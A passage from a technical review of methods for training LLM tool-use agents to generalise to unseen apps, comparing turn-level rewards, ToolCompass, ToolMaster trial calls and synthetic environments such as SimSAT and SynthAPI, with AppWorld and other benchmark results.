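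The turn's final score also includes later rewards, each multiplied by 0.9 for every turn of delay. Suppose a task needs two calls and an answer, each of which earns a reward of 1, and two attempts pass it. If one attempt goes straight to the right calls, its first turn scores 1 + 0.9 + 0.81, or 2.71. If the other begins with a trial call, its first turn scores only 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73, or 2.44. Training therefore favours the direct opening, whereas a reward based only on the outcome would be the same for both attempts.

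Discouraging trial calls is reasonable on a familiar app, because the agent could have known the right call. But the agent may learn from these apps that trial calls are never worth making, and avoid them on an app where it needs them.

Qu and colleagues' own results don't support this. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on FTRL and tested them on two other benchmarks, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and ToolHop, whose questions need chains of tools. Their method beat GRPO by about five points on each benchmark at both sizes. The 8-billion-parameter model made 14% fewer calls than before training, and the share of its calls that succeeded rose from 19% to 28%.

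When they increased a penalty for calls without a partner, a larger share of the agent's calls led to a solved part of the question, but the agent solved slightly fewer parts. They suggest that a strong penalty may stop the agent from making exploratory calls it needs.

Fang and colleagues ran their method, ToolCompass, on AppWorld, using the API calls in AppWorld's reference solutions. The table compares it with other methods they trained on the same 90 tasks, including ToolMaster, which uses demonstrations to train agents to make trial calls.

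| Method | 4B: Test-Normal | 4B: Test-Challenge | 4B: drop | 9B: Test-Normal | 9B: Test-Challenge | 9B: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 58.3 | 56.8 | 1.5 | 70.8 | 61.2 | 9.7 |
| LOOP | 65.9 | 59.0 | 6.9 | 71.0 | 67.2 | 3.9 |
| MatchTIR | 69.1 | 54.0 | 15.1 | 75.6 | 58.3 | 17.3 |
| ToolMaster | 60.1 | 57.6 | 2.6 | 71.4 | 61.9 | 9.6 |
| ToolCompass | 70.6 | 64.8 | 5.9 | 78.2 | 70.0 | 8.2 |

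The models are Qwen3.5 with 4 and 9 billion parameters. At both sizes, MatchTIR beat GRPO on familiar apps and scored 2.9 points lower on unseen ones. A gap that small on 417 tasks could easily be chance, but Fang and colleagues found much the same with four other turn-level methods. One was *TRACE* (2026), which needs no reference calls. It rewards a call that makes the correct answer more predictable to a second model with fixed weights. With the smaller model, all five turn-level methods beat GRPO on familiar apps and scored below it on unseen ones, and with the larger model, four of the five scored below it on unseen apps.

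All five comparisons use the same GRPO scores, which makes this pattern less convincing. Ma and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO and reached 66.3 on Test-Normal and 46.5 on Test-Challenge. All five methods would have beaten their GRPO model on unseen apps. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the two groups' GRPO scores are within two points of each other, so that comparison is more reliable.

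The size of the drop between splits is also poor evidence against MatchTIR, because a method can widen the gap just by doing better on familiar apps. In Fang and colleagues' tests, MatchTIR dropped by 15 and 17 points, more than GRPO did. Models with no AppWorld training dropped by 3 to 15 points. But Ma and colleagues' GRPO models dropped by 20 and 12 points, and Pu and colleagues' agent, trained with only an outcome reward, dropped by 19, from 86.9 to 67.6. MatchTIR's score on unseen apps was below GRPO's, which is stronger evidence against it.

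### Rewarding progress, or allowing more attempts

Turn-level supervision doesn't have to compare the agent with a known solution. In Ma and colleagues' method, ProCredit, the training software reruns the task's tests after every turn and rewards the turn for any change in the share that pass:

$$r_t = 0.5\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$$

Here $\Phi_t$ is the share of initially failing tests that pass after turn $t$. A turn that undoes earlier progress gets a negative reward, and one that only reads information gets zero. A turn's total is the sum of its own reward, all later rewards and the outcome reward. The method subtracts the average total for that task from this sum, then adds an advantage for the whole attempt.

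Suppose a user asks an agent to move their wake-up alarm earlier and switch off their two other alarms, and a separate test checks each change. The agent reads the list of alarms, moves the wake-up alarm, switches off one of the others and then wrongly declares the task finished.

| Turn | Share of tests passed | Reward | Total from this turn on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the list | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
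| Moves the wake-up alarm | 1/3 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Switches off one alarm | 2/3 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Declares the task finished | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

This method rewards the agent as much for reading the list as for making the change that follows. The agent can therefore look things up without losing reward, whereas MatchTIR allows this only if the lookup appears in the reference solution. But this method would reward a pointless lookup in the same place just as much, so it doesn't separate useful trials from wasted ones.

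On unseen apps, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 53.0 with ProCredit and 46.5 with GRPO, and the 9-billion-parameter model scored 63.9 with ProCredit and 60.8 with GRPO. A 35-billion-parameter model scored 68.1 with ProCredit and 66.7 with GRPO, a difference well within the variation between training runs. On familiar apps, ProCredit scored four to five points higher than GRPO at all three sizes. So turn-level supervision can help on unseen apps, at least in small models, if it scores what the agent has achieved and lets the agent choose how to achieve it.

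The timing of the reward mattered. When Ma and colleagues added the share of tests passed at the end to the score for the whole attempt, without crediting individual turns, the model did not consistently beat one trained with GRPO.

GiGPO used the same progress rewards but discounted later ones, multiplying them by 0.95 per turn. With the largest model, it scored 41.4 on unseen apps, 25 points below GRPO. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the discount, which shortened the agent's attempts and made it fail the hard tasks. MatchTIR discounts more steeply, at 0.9 per turn, which may partly explain why it stops early on AppWorld. If so, comparing calls with a reference solution is not the only cause. Nobody has tested this directly, but Qu and colleagues found that scores kept improving as they raised the discount factor from 0.1 to 0.9.

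Pu and colleagues argue that developers don't need turn-level rewards at all. A partial reward, they point out, can encourage progress that leads the attempt in the wrong direction. They think researchers resort to such rewards because their models make too few attempts at each task to produce the mix of passes and failures that an outcome reward needs. If each attempt passes with probability $p$, the chance of such a mix in $n$ attempts is

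$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

If the model passes a hard task 5% of the time, the chance that at least one attempt passes is 34% with eight attempts and 81% with 32. Pu and colleagues used 32. They also let the trained agent take more turns at test time, so that it could waste some and still finish the task. Where each turn takes little time or compute, that may be the simplest solution. It uses more compute in training and at run time, and the resulting scores aren't comparable with those of agents held to 40 turns.

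### How ToolCompass groups calls by function

Fang and colleagues wanted the agent to choose better trials under the same limit. They began by examining the internals of a model they had trained with GRPO. Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and the model tends to treat tokens with similar representations in similar ways. In the trained model, calls to the same app had similar representations even when they did different things, while calls that did the same thing in different apps had very different representations.

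The researchers think this explains the wasted trials. If the model represents a song search mainly as a Spotify call, what it has learned about searching won't help it much on Amazon. The agent then tries unrelated calls before finding a useful one.

ToolCompass adds a second training objective that pulls together calls with the same function. This objective needs a function label for every API in the training apps, so Fang and colleagues had GPT-5.6-sol sort AppWorld's APIs into the 14 classes, using written rules for borderline cases. For example, any API that moves money counts as a transfer, even if its name contains "create". They did not label the helper apps' APIs, so the objective does not apply to documentation calls.

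During training, the model's eighth layer supplies a representation of each call's last token. A small extra network, called a projection head, converts this into a vector of 128 numbers, scaled to length 1. Each function class has a prototype, also a vector of length 1, which starts in a random direction. After every batch, the prototype moves a tenth of the way towards the average direction of that batch's calls in its class.

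The similarity between a call $z$ and a prototype $\mu_k$ is their dot product, $\mu_k \cdot z$, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The method turns the similarities into a probability that the call belongs to class $k$:

$$p(k \mid z) = \frac{e^{\mu_k \cdot z/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\mu_j \cdot z/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$, set to 0.4, controls how much of the probability goes to the closest prototype. The formula comes from modelling each class as a von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve on the surface of a sphere.

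The variation loss is small when each of the $N$ calls in a batch is close to the prototype of its own class $c_i$:

$$L_{\text{var}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(c_i \mid z_i)$$

The separation loss is small when the average direction of each class in the batch, $\bar z_k$, is far from the prototypes of the other classes. With $K$ classes in all and $B$ of them in the batch, it is

$$L_{\text{sep}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{k} \ln\left[\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq k} e^{\bar z_k \cdot \mu_j/\tau}\right]$$

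Training minimises these together with the ordinary loss from GRPO or another method:

$$L = L_{\text{GRPO}} + 0.02\,(L_{\text{var}} + 2L_{\text{sep}})$$

Suppose there are only three classes (search, organise and delete) and the batch contains one call, a product search. The similarity values are invented.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the search prototype | 0.2 | 0.8 |
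| Similarity to the organise prototype | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Similarity to the delete prototype | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of the search class | 16% | 74% |
| Variation loss | 1.81 | 0.31 |
| Separation loss | 1.43 | 0.28 |
| Amount added to the total loss | 0.093 | 0.017 |

At first the call looks more like adding something to a playlist than like a search, and both losses are high. Training can lower them by changing the model's weights so that the call's representation moves towards the search prototype.

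After training, the developer discards the projection head and the prototypes, so the agent runs like any other model of its size. The extra objective adds less than 1% to the training time.

The objective affects the agent's choices only indirectly. It uses the representation of a call the model has already written, and it changes only the layers up to the eighth. Fang and colleagues propose that the same layers help the model choose its next call, so a better grouping there should improve its choices.

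### More useful trials and fewer wasted ones

ToolCompass had the highest scores in the comparison, on both splits and with both model sizes. On unseen apps, it beat GRPO by 7.9 points with the smaller model and 8.9 with the larger one. Its leads over LOOP were smaller, at 5.8 and 2.9 points. The 2.9-point lead is fairly weak evidence that ToolCompass is better than LOOP with the larger model, because ToolCompass's score there had a standard deviation of 1.9 points over three training runs.

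The added objective also helped other training methods. Fang and colleagues combined it with rejection sampling and with DMPO, which trains the model to prefer better attempts to worse ones. Scores on unseen apps rose by three to four points with the smaller model. With the larger one, they rose by 10.7 points for rejection sampling and 6.2 for DMPO, though both still scored well below GRPO.

The researchers had GPT-5.6-sol label every call on Test-Challenge tasks to find out whether the agent explored differently. A direct call performs a required step or gets information the task needs. A useful trial is a plausible attempt that reveals something new about what an API does or how to call it. A wasted trial is unrelated, repeats an earlier call or reveals nothing new. For each call, the researchers gave GPT-5.6-sol the history and the immediate reply, but not what happened later or whether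 the attempt passed.

| Calls per task | GRPO | MatchTIR | ToolCompass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All calls | 31.6 | 20.9 | 26.5 |
| Useful trials | 10.5 | 4.2 | 12.6 |

MatchTIR made a third fewer calls than GRPO, but it made fewer than half as many useful trials. Per task, ToolCompass made five fewer calls than GRPO and two more useful trials, because wasted calls fell from 12.8 (about 40% of calls) to 4.1 (15%).

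These labels involve some judgement. Three people labelled a sample of 200 calls and agreed reasonably well (Fleiss's kappa of 0.73), and the judge matched their final labels on 86% of the calls. A 14% error rate is too small to explain a threefold difference in wasted trials, unless the errors strongly favour one agent.

In a Gmail task, the agents had to replace the wrong attachment in a draft with a photograph and send the email. The ToolCompass agent first tried to upload an empty list, and the error showed that it needed at least one file path. It then gave a folder and learned that the path had to lead to a file. It uploaded the photograph once it gave the full path, and it finished the task after 22 calls, three of them wasted. The GRPO agent also succeeded, but it wasted 10 of its 28 calls, mostly on checking other mailbox folders and repeating itself. The MatchTIR agent stopped after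 24 calls without sending the email. It had also stopped early in the gift-wrapping task, after 15 calls, without trying to order.

MatchTIR therefore failed both tasks because it didn't finish them. Useful trials might have helped, but so might a training signal that gave more weight to the last step. Fang and colleagues chose these two tasks as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how common such failures are.

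### Whether the grouping explains the gain

Adding the objective to training raised the scores in an experiment that compared it with plain GRPO. This doesn't prove the proposed explanation, that the model explores better because it groups calls by function. The objective changes the representations and the behaviour together, and it could improve the behaviour in another way, such as by making training more stable.

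Fang and colleagues compared the prototype-based method with two other ways of using the same labels, which helps a little. In one, they trained the 4-billion-parameter model to name the class of each call with a simple classifier. In the other, they used supervised contrastive learning, a standard technique that pulls examples of the same class together without prototypes.

| Added to GRPO | Test-Normal | Test-Challenge |
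|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.3 | 56.8 |
| Classifier | 69.1 | 57.3 |
| Contrastive learning | 60.7 | 61.6 |
| ToolCompass | 70.6 | 64.8 |

The classifier used the same labels but hardly helped on unseen apps. The two methods that directly pull calls of the same class together did help on those apps, which fits the explanation that grouping calls by function improves the scores. Giving ToolCompass randomly shuffled labels would be a more decisive test. If the scores rose just as much, grouping by function couldn't be the reason.

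ToolCompass did not help more on unseen apps than on familiar ones, although the explanation also predicts that it should, because unseen apps require the agent to transfer what it knows. In log-odds, the smaller model gained 0.54 on familiar apps and 0.33 on unseen ones, and the larger model gained 0.39 on both. The method seems to make the agent better at using APIs in general, and this carries over to Amazon and Gmail.

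Fang and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter model on FTRL alone and then tested it on AppWorld. It passed 53.0% of all the test tasks with GRPO, only four points less than after training on AppWorld itself, and 60.5% with ToolCompass. These results are hard to interpret without the model's score before training in the same setup. Ma and colleagues' scores for the untrained model work out at about 13% over the same tasks. Either most of what training teaches has little to do with AppWorld, or the model started from a much higher level in Fang and colleagues' setup.

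The scores may also be slightly too high. The researchers report that they chose the method's settings on AppWorld's development tasks. But they also published test results for other values of six settings, such as the temperature and the layer, and their chosen value did best in all six cases. The development tasks may just be a good guide to the test tasks, but a developer who uses the method on new apps should still expect a somewhat smaller gain.

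The same caution applies to the competing methods, because Fang and colleagues ran them all themselves. They used the same starting model, training tasks and turn limit for every method where they could. But researchers know their own method best, and a competing method may need settings or data that they didn't try.

Labelling is a small obstacle, because a language model can sort a few hundred APIs from their specifications and the method never needs labels for the unseen apps. A more serious limit is that the method helps most when the new app shares functions with the old ones, as Amazon and Gmail do.

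The FTRL test of new functions held out the tools that calculate, analyse or identify something. On questions that needed these tools, ToolCompass scored 60.4 and GRPO scored 56.7. The gain is encouraging but small, and these tools answer questions without changing anything.

### Demonstrating trial calls

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction*, introduce ToolMaster, which, unlike ToolCompass, shows the agent demonstrations of good trials. They told a large model, DeepSeek-V3.1, to test the tools on sample inputs before starting the task, check each result and change its plan after a failure. They kept only trajectories that solved the task and contained a plan, a tool test and a check of the results. After training a small model to imitate these on 1,500 requests, they trained it with GRPO on 800 more. The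 GRPO reward was one point for using the right format and one for a correct answer, as judged by another model.

In one example, an agent had to compare the length of two people's first names. It began by testing the tool that extracts first names on both full names in the question. The tool worked, and the agent answered correctly. A model trained to match reference calls invented an argument, `output_format`, that the tools didn't accept, and never recovered. The successful agent's tests took two calls, one of which returned a name it didn't need.

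Gao and colleagues tested the method on TMDB and ToolHop, two benchmarks they hadn't trained on. TMDB contains questions about films and offers more than 50 APIs.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: TMDB | Qwen2.5-7B: ToolHop | Qwen3-8B: TMDB | Qwen3-8B: ToolHop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0 | 16.7 | 79.0 | 38.6 |
| Imitation of ordinary trajectories | 65.0 | 27.4 | 70.0 | 43.7 |
| Reward for the share of calls that succeed | 56.0 | 29.1 | 81.0 | 40.3 |
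| ToolMaster | 86.0 | 37.4 | 82.0 | 45.0 |

The older Qwen2.5 improved a lot. Qwen3-8B started out much better, and on that model ToolMaster beat the best alternative by only about one point on each benchmark.

On the benchmark they trained for, Gao and colleagues tested how much the trial calls contributed. Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.4 with the full method, 61.5 when the demonstrations left out the trials and corrections, and 58.5 with no demonstrations.

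Failures on ToolHop fall into three kinds: the agent doesn't call all the tools it needs, a call fails or returns nothing useful, or the agent reasons badly about the results. Of these, ToolMaster reduced failed calls the most, as one would expect if testing a tool teaches the agent how to call it.

Trial calls also seemed to reduce the agent's preference for tools whose documentation resembled that of the training tools. With trial calls, it used familiar-looking and unfamiliar-looking tools about equally often. ToolCompass relies on similarity between old and new tools, so it could conceivably strengthen this preference when a new tool resembles an old one but works differently.

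When Fang and colleagues ran ToolMaster on AppWorld, it did little better than GRPO, leading by 0.7 points on unseen apps at both model sizes. AppWorld has only 90 training tasks, compared with the 2,300 requests that Gao and colleagues used, so the model may have seen too few demonstrations. AppWorld's specifications also contain much of the information that a trial call would reveal, so the agent has less to gain from testing each tool.

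Trial calls can change data, so Gao and colleagues recommend safeguards or a sandbox for an agent trained to make them. Most of their own test questions only require looking things up. In the gift-wrapping task, the ToolCompass agent called `place_order` after guessing that the payment card and address were both numbered 1. The call failed because neither belonged to the user, and the error message included an instruction to look up the right ones. The judge counted this as a useful trial. If the guesses had matched a different card and address belonging to the user, the agent would have bought the earphones and sent them to the wrong place.

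## Widening the range of applications in the training data

An agent trained on AppWorld's seven familiar apps can do well by remembering their APIs. If the training data cover dozens of apps, memory becomes less useful, but listing an app's APIs and reading their specifications helps with every app. Ideally, the agent learns this routine and repeats it on an app it has never seen. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) defines an environment as a set of executable rules and argues more broadly that agents need new rules to generalise, as well as more tasks and trajectories under the old ones.

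Writing all those apps and filling them with believable data is difficult, and since 2023 researchers have mostly given this work to language models. For *ToolAlpaca* (2023), models simulated the use of invented tools. Training on about 3,900 of these cases raised the share of answers accepted by human reviewers from 16% to 73% for one small Vicuna model and from 25% to 75% for another. The variety of tools mattered for generalisation. In the same year, Yujia Qin and colleagues built ToolLLM on more than 16,000 real APIs.

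Both datasets consist mostly of lookups, so an agent trained on them rarely has to deal with the consequences of its own calls. An agent in AppWorld has to deal with them because, for example, a call that empties a cart changes what the next call returns.

### How SimSAT simulates an app

Lee and colleagues set out to produce training data with such changes without building working apps. Their pipeline, SimSAT, starts from the names of 12 domains, such as travel, food and health, and finance. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented 65 apps in these domains and wrote specifications for 1,062 APIs, with no code or databases behind them.

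A second model, GLM-4.7, wrote requests that the APIs could satisfy. The prompts varied the difficulty, the number of apps and the balance between reading and changing data, and they steered the model towards the APIs it had used least. A judge rejected about two thirds of the requests. The model then shortened most of the rest, because its first drafts tended to spell out every step for the agent.

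In the next stage, GLM-5.1 acted as both the teacher, which tried to carry out each request by writing code, and the simulator, which generated the apps' replies. For each call, the simulator received the API's specification, the arguments, the request, the user's details and all earlier calls to the same app. Ordinary software first checked the arguments and returned an error if one was missing or had the wrong type, so the teacher could learn from a failed call much as it would in a real app.

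In one trajectory, the user wants to remove everything over $20 from a food-delivery cart:

| What the teacher does | What the simulator returns |
|---|---|
| Logs in and opens the cart | Ribeye at $28.99, salmon at $24.50, two burgers at $14.99, a salad at $11.99 and pasta at $16.99, for a total of $126.00 with fee and tax |
| Removes the ribeye and the salmon | New totals of $94.54 and $67.96 |
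| Opens the cart again | The burgers, the salad and the pasta, for a total of $67.96 |

The simulator invented the cart when the teacher opened it, and its later replies had to be consistent with that cart. In this case even the tax is correct to the cent, but the simulator isn't always this reliable. A stronger model rated 96% of a sample of 26,716 replies valid, but only 89% of the replies that depended on an earlier change.

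Finally, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged each completed trajectory three times and kept those with at least two positive verdicts. People who checked 200 of these decisions agreed with 95% of them. The final dataset has 13,506 trajectories, 6,265 with Python code for AppWorld and 7,241 with single structured calls for OfficeBench. Writing the 65 apps cost less than $6. Generating and judging a trajectory cost about $0.54, but only 53% of the requests led to a usable trajectory, so each usable one cost more than that.

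### Scores without any AppWorld training

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned seven Qwen models on this data and compared it with five existing synthetic datasets. The table shows Test-Challenge scores for four of the models.

| Training data | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | 16.3 | 17.3 | 15.4 |
| ToolAlpaca | 4.9 | 12.8 | 17.3 | 15.7 |
| ToolACE | 8.8 | 15.7 | 10.9 | 12.4 |
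| Nemotron | 14.4 | 30.0 | 17.5 | 20.8 |
| Simia | 1.4 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| SynthAgent | 1.3 | 6.8 | 4.4 | 6.3 |
| SimSAT, simulator without memory | 40.6 | 49.2 | 32.0 | 45.1 |
| SimSAT | 43.7 | 53.7 | 58.8 | 65.4 |

The gains are very large for models that had never seen an AppWorld app, which shows that imitation can work very well on unseen apps when the demonstrations come from a teacher that had to look things up. Qwen3.5-9B reached 65.4 with SimSAT, compared with about 61 in the two studies that trained the same model with GRPO on AppWorld's own tasks. This doesn't show that SimSAT is better, because the setups differ and its agent had 50 turns instead of 40.

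Very small models gained less. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.1 to 6.3, although Qwen3.5-2B reached 27.0.

Both splits are unseen for these models, so the difference between their scores on the two also indicates how much harder Test-Challenge is. All seven scored between 8 and 13 points lower on it than on Test-Normal. A drop of about nine points in an agent trained on AppWorld is therefore no sign of poor transfer, but the 20-point drop of Ma and colleagues' smallest GRPO model is larger than difficulty alone would explain.

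The estimate that difficulty accounts for 8 to 13 points is rough and may be too high. Three quarters of SimSAT's Python trajectories use a single app, and Test-Challenge tasks involve more apps than Test-Normal tasks. Test-Challenge may therefore be harder for SimSAT's agents than for an agent with more practice at combining apps.

### Whether breadth explains the gain

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 3,524 trajectories from three domains, then on the same number from progressively more domains. The combined score on AppWorld and OfficeBench rose steadily, from 62.5% with three domains to 67.7% with all twelve. Because the amount of data was fixed, they credit the gain to the wider range of domains.

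With every test task weighted equally, the untrained model scored about 22% and the model trained on the full dataset about 68%. Training on just three domains, with 17 apps between them, provided nearly nine tenths of that improvement. Once all twelve domains were included, going from 3,524 trajectories to the full dataset barely raised the score.

The five points from the other nine domains may also have a simpler cause, which is that those domains added apps resembling the ones in the test. The first three domains were document authoring, file and data operations, and social apps. Shopping, entertainment and finance came later, and AppWorld has a shop, a music service and two money apps. A developer could separate the two explanations by adding the domains in several random orders, or by leaving out shopping and checking performance on the Amazon tasks.

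The simulator without memory was given only the specification and arguments of the current call, so its responses might show the ribeye back in the cart after the agent had removed it. Every model scored lower on both benchmarks when trained on its data. But Qwen3-8B still gained 33 points on Test-Challenge, compared with 36 from the full SimSAT. Memory mattered much more for the newer models, and accounted for 27 of Qwen3.5-4B's 42 points. It is unclear why the two families differ so much.

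What can an agent learn from apps that forget what it did? It can learn to look up specifications, log in, loop over pages, write working code and mark the task complete, because none of these depends on consistent replies. SimSAT teaches them in almost exactly the form that AppWorld requires. The apps are new, but much of the interface is the same:

- The teacher worked from an AppWorld agent prompt, with the same three documentation calls.
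- Gemini received six APIs from one of AppWorld's own apps as models for the new specifications.
- Every new app has a login that returns an access token, and its lists return five items per page by default, as in AppWorld.
- The judge had orders to reject any AppWorld-style trajectory in which the teacher called an API before reading its documentation.

Because of the last rule, SimSAT's agents would have learned to look things up even from 20 APIs, since every demonstration they copied did so. Their lookups are therefore not evidence that breadth teaches the habit by giving agents more APIs (1,062 here) than they can remember. The judge also had to reject trajectories with irrelevant or repeated calls, and the software stopped any attempt that used an app the request didn't need. The data therefore contain a lot of careful reading and few mistakes, so an agent trained on them may be less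 prepared for documentation that leaves something out.

The shared interface is fine if the aim is to do well on AppWorld, but it makes the score of 65.4 better evidence of performance on new apps behind a familiar interface than on new software in general. A developer with a different platform could use the same method but would need to generate apps that follow that platform's conventions.

The OfficeBench results only partly address this objection. Qwen3.5-9B gained 10.6 points on two-app tasks and 13.6 on three-app tasks. These gains were smaller than on AppWorld, where it started much lower. But more than half of SimSAT's trajectories use OfficeBench's output format, so the model was already familiar with the interface there too.

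The quality of the demonstrations mattered at least as much as the number of domains. When the weaker GLM-4.7 replaced GLM-5.1 as the teacher, Qwen3-8B lost 9 points on Test-Challenge and Qwen3.5-9B lost 11. Removing the teacher's written reasoning lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score by about 20 points. This second experiment does not isolate demonstration quality, however, because a model trained on turns with empty reasoning also learns to act without reasoning at test time, which would hurt it even if it had learned the same things about apps.

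The amount of training data doesn't explain the result. Nemotron, the best of the other datasets, has about 11 times as many tokens as SimSAT, but its trajectories average only five steps.

### Why SynthAgent's data helped in one study and hurt in another

In the table above, SynthAgent's data cut Qwen3-8B's score from 7.8 to 1.3. SynthAgent's own paper, *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reports large gains with the same model in tests on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service conversations, and on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. On τ²-bench's retail tasks, Qwen3-8B went from 32.5 to 57.2, well above the 44.7 scored by Qwen3-32B without this training.

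Lee and colleagues suggest that SynthAgent's simulator is at fault. It stores each reply and reuses it when the call is repeated, so an agent that reads a list, changes it and reads it again gets the old list back. Lyu and colleagues stored replies deliberately, because they were using reinforcement learning and wanted the rewards to depend on the model's choices rather than on variation in the simulator's answers to the same call.

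This can't be the main explanation, because SimSAT's own simulator without memory tracked changes at least as badly, yet its data raised the same model to 40.6.

The training method is a more likely explanation. Lyu and colleagues trained their models with GRPO, whereas the comparison with SimSAT used supervised fine-tuning for every dataset. In an appendix experiment by Lyu and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning on the same amount of data helped much less than GRPO. They think reinforcement learning did better because the model tried a wider range of approaches. This is consistent with *DIVE* (2026), a study of varied synthetic tool tasks, in which the variety of call patterns kept growing during reinforcement learning as accuracy improved.

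But that would explain only a smaller gain, not a loss, so there must have been another cause. The most likely one is that training on SynthAgent teaches habits that don't suit AppWorld. Each of SynthAgent's 15,096 tasks comes with its own set of about four tools, whose specifications are already in the prompt. The agent never has to search for an API, and it makes structured calls instead of writing Python. A model trained to copy thousands of such trajectories may stop searching for APIs and writing Python, both of which AppWorld requires.

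SynthAgent's agents also learn to ask questions. In one task, the user wants a weekly family newsletter for an elderly relative but doesn't mention the voice recording it should be based on. The simulated user reveals this only if the agent asks. When Lyu and colleagues left such details in the requests, the model scored only 35.3 on the retail tasks, slightly below the 38.2 it reached after training on mathematics and web searches alone. So the tool tasks mostly taught the model to get information from a user. This helps in customer service but not in standard AppWorld tasks, where no user answers the agent's questions.

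Simia shows a similar pattern. Fine-tuning on its data, which is based on OfficeBench's own APIs, raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on OfficeBench's two-app tasks from 22.8 to 40.4, but lowered nearly every larger model's score on AppWorld to close to zero. Neither study tested which habit caused the harm. One could test this by rewriting SynthAgent's tasks so that the agent has to fetch the specifications through documentation calls, and repeating the fine-tuning.

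### Transfer from real APIs

Synthetic data can also start from real APIs. Most pipelines write a request first and then ask a model to solve it, which favours requests the model can already handle. *GOAT* (Min, Jung and colleagues, 2025) makes the API calls first and writes the request afterwards.

The method uses the documentation to find APIs whose output can serve as another's input. It tests the likely links with real calls, then picks connected groups of up to four APIs and runs them in order. Finally, a model writes a user request that matches what the calls achieved. For example, a film search followed by a lookup of that film's keywords becomes a request for the keywords of *The Shawshank Redemption*.

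GOAT is mainly meant to train an agent for APIs the developer already has, but Min and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B on tools absent from training. "Right APIs" measures the overlap between the APIs the agent chose and the correct ones.

| Tasks in GOAT's benchmark | Right APIs, before and after | Solved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Several tools, familiar | 9.7 → 59.4 | 7.2 → 12.3 |
| Several tools, unseen | 15.5 → 42.5 | 13.5 → 21.2 |
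| One tool, familiar | 18.2 → 69.1 | 7.9 → 16.5 |
| One tool, unseen | 18.5 → 42.3 | 21.2 → 28.8 |

Training improved the choice of APIs about half as much on unseen tools as on familiar ones. The share of tasks solved rose about equally on both but stayed low.

The team then tested the agent on RestBench, whose film and music APIs don't overlap with the training data. On the film questions, the success rate rose from 1% to 10%, close to the 12% that the same model reached after training on those APIs. On the music questions, it rose from 10.5% to 14.0%, or two more questions out of 57, while direct training brought it to 21.1%. Min and colleagues describe generalisation to unseen APIs as limited.

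These results provide little evidence about exploration, because a separate search model picked out five relevant documents for each request and the agent planned all its calls from them in one step. The team also fine-tuned the search model, so some of the improvement may come from it.

During fine-tuning, GOAT excluded the values of arguments from the loss, a simple change that other developers could adopt. The model therefore learned which arguments a call needs without learning to reproduce a particular film title or ID. On familiar tools, this raised the overlap with the right APIs from 44.0 to 59.4 for tasks with several tools. The share of those tasks solved barely changed, but the share of single-tool tasks solved rose from 9.9 to 16.5.

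### Simulated apps that run as code

A language model simulating an app can lose information from earlier in the session. A program that stores this information in a database avoids the problem, and language models can now write such programs well enough to produce them in bulk.

In *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling*, Fang, Cai and colleagues (2025) collected more than 30,000 APIs and grouped them into over 1,000 domains by how similar their parameters were. For each domain, they generated a database structure and Python code for the tools. A teacher model then handled requests from simulated users, and they kept the trajectories that left the database in the right state. For requests that did not change the database, the tool calls had to match the planned ones exactly. They deliberately kept successful trajectories that contained failed calls, so the data include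 some examples of recovering from errors.

The resulting AgentScaler models are versions of Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters. On τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the smallest model's score rose from 28.7 to 48.2 and the largest model's from 26.3 to 55.3. The smallest model gained less on retail tasks (6 points) and airline tasks (4 points).

AgentScaler uses a thousand domains, but it is weak evidence that breadth helps with unseen apps. The team didn't vary the number of domains. They also compared their generated code for some τ-bench domains with the benchmark's own code and found the two very similar, so those domains may not have been new to the models. The test they call out-of-distribution is the Chinese version of a benchmark they also used in English. The smallest model's overall score on it rose from 43.9 to 65.6, but it tests a change of language more than a change of application.

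Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, did vary the number of apps. Their pipeline, SynthAPI, used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write 64 working apps with 10,472 APIs, along with a test and a solution for every task. The pipeline kept only tasks whose test failed at the start and passed after the solution ran. The agent has to list apps, list their tools and open the documentation, much as in AppWorld. The team collected trajectories from GLM-5.2 and trained 849 models on different mixtures of them.

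The best number of apps to train on depended on the number of training tasks. With 64 to 512 tasks, a 9-billion-parameter model did best when all the tasks came from eight apps. With 4,096 or more, 64 apps were clearly better. The researchers suggest that when data is limited, a model learns faster by concentrating on a few sets of tools. A developer who can collect only a few hundred trajectories may therefore do better with a handful of apps.

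Repeating a request with different data followed the same pattern. Up to 512 tasks, it was best to write a new request every time. Beyond 4,096, it was better to reuse each request with four different databases. The team summarised these results in a formula for the score on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$P = \sigma\big(c_0 + c_A \log_2(A S D)\big)\;\sigma\big(b_0 + b_T \log_2 T\big)^{\nu}$$

Here $A$ is the number of apps, $T$ the number of requests per app, $S$ the number of databases per request and $D$ the amount of data in each database, including irrelevant records. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the results. The first factor sets a ceiling on the score, and writing more requests per app brings the score closer to that ceiling. For the largest training runs, which the team left out of the fitting, the formula had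 an average error of 0.03, compared with 0.17 for a formula based only on the total number of tasks.

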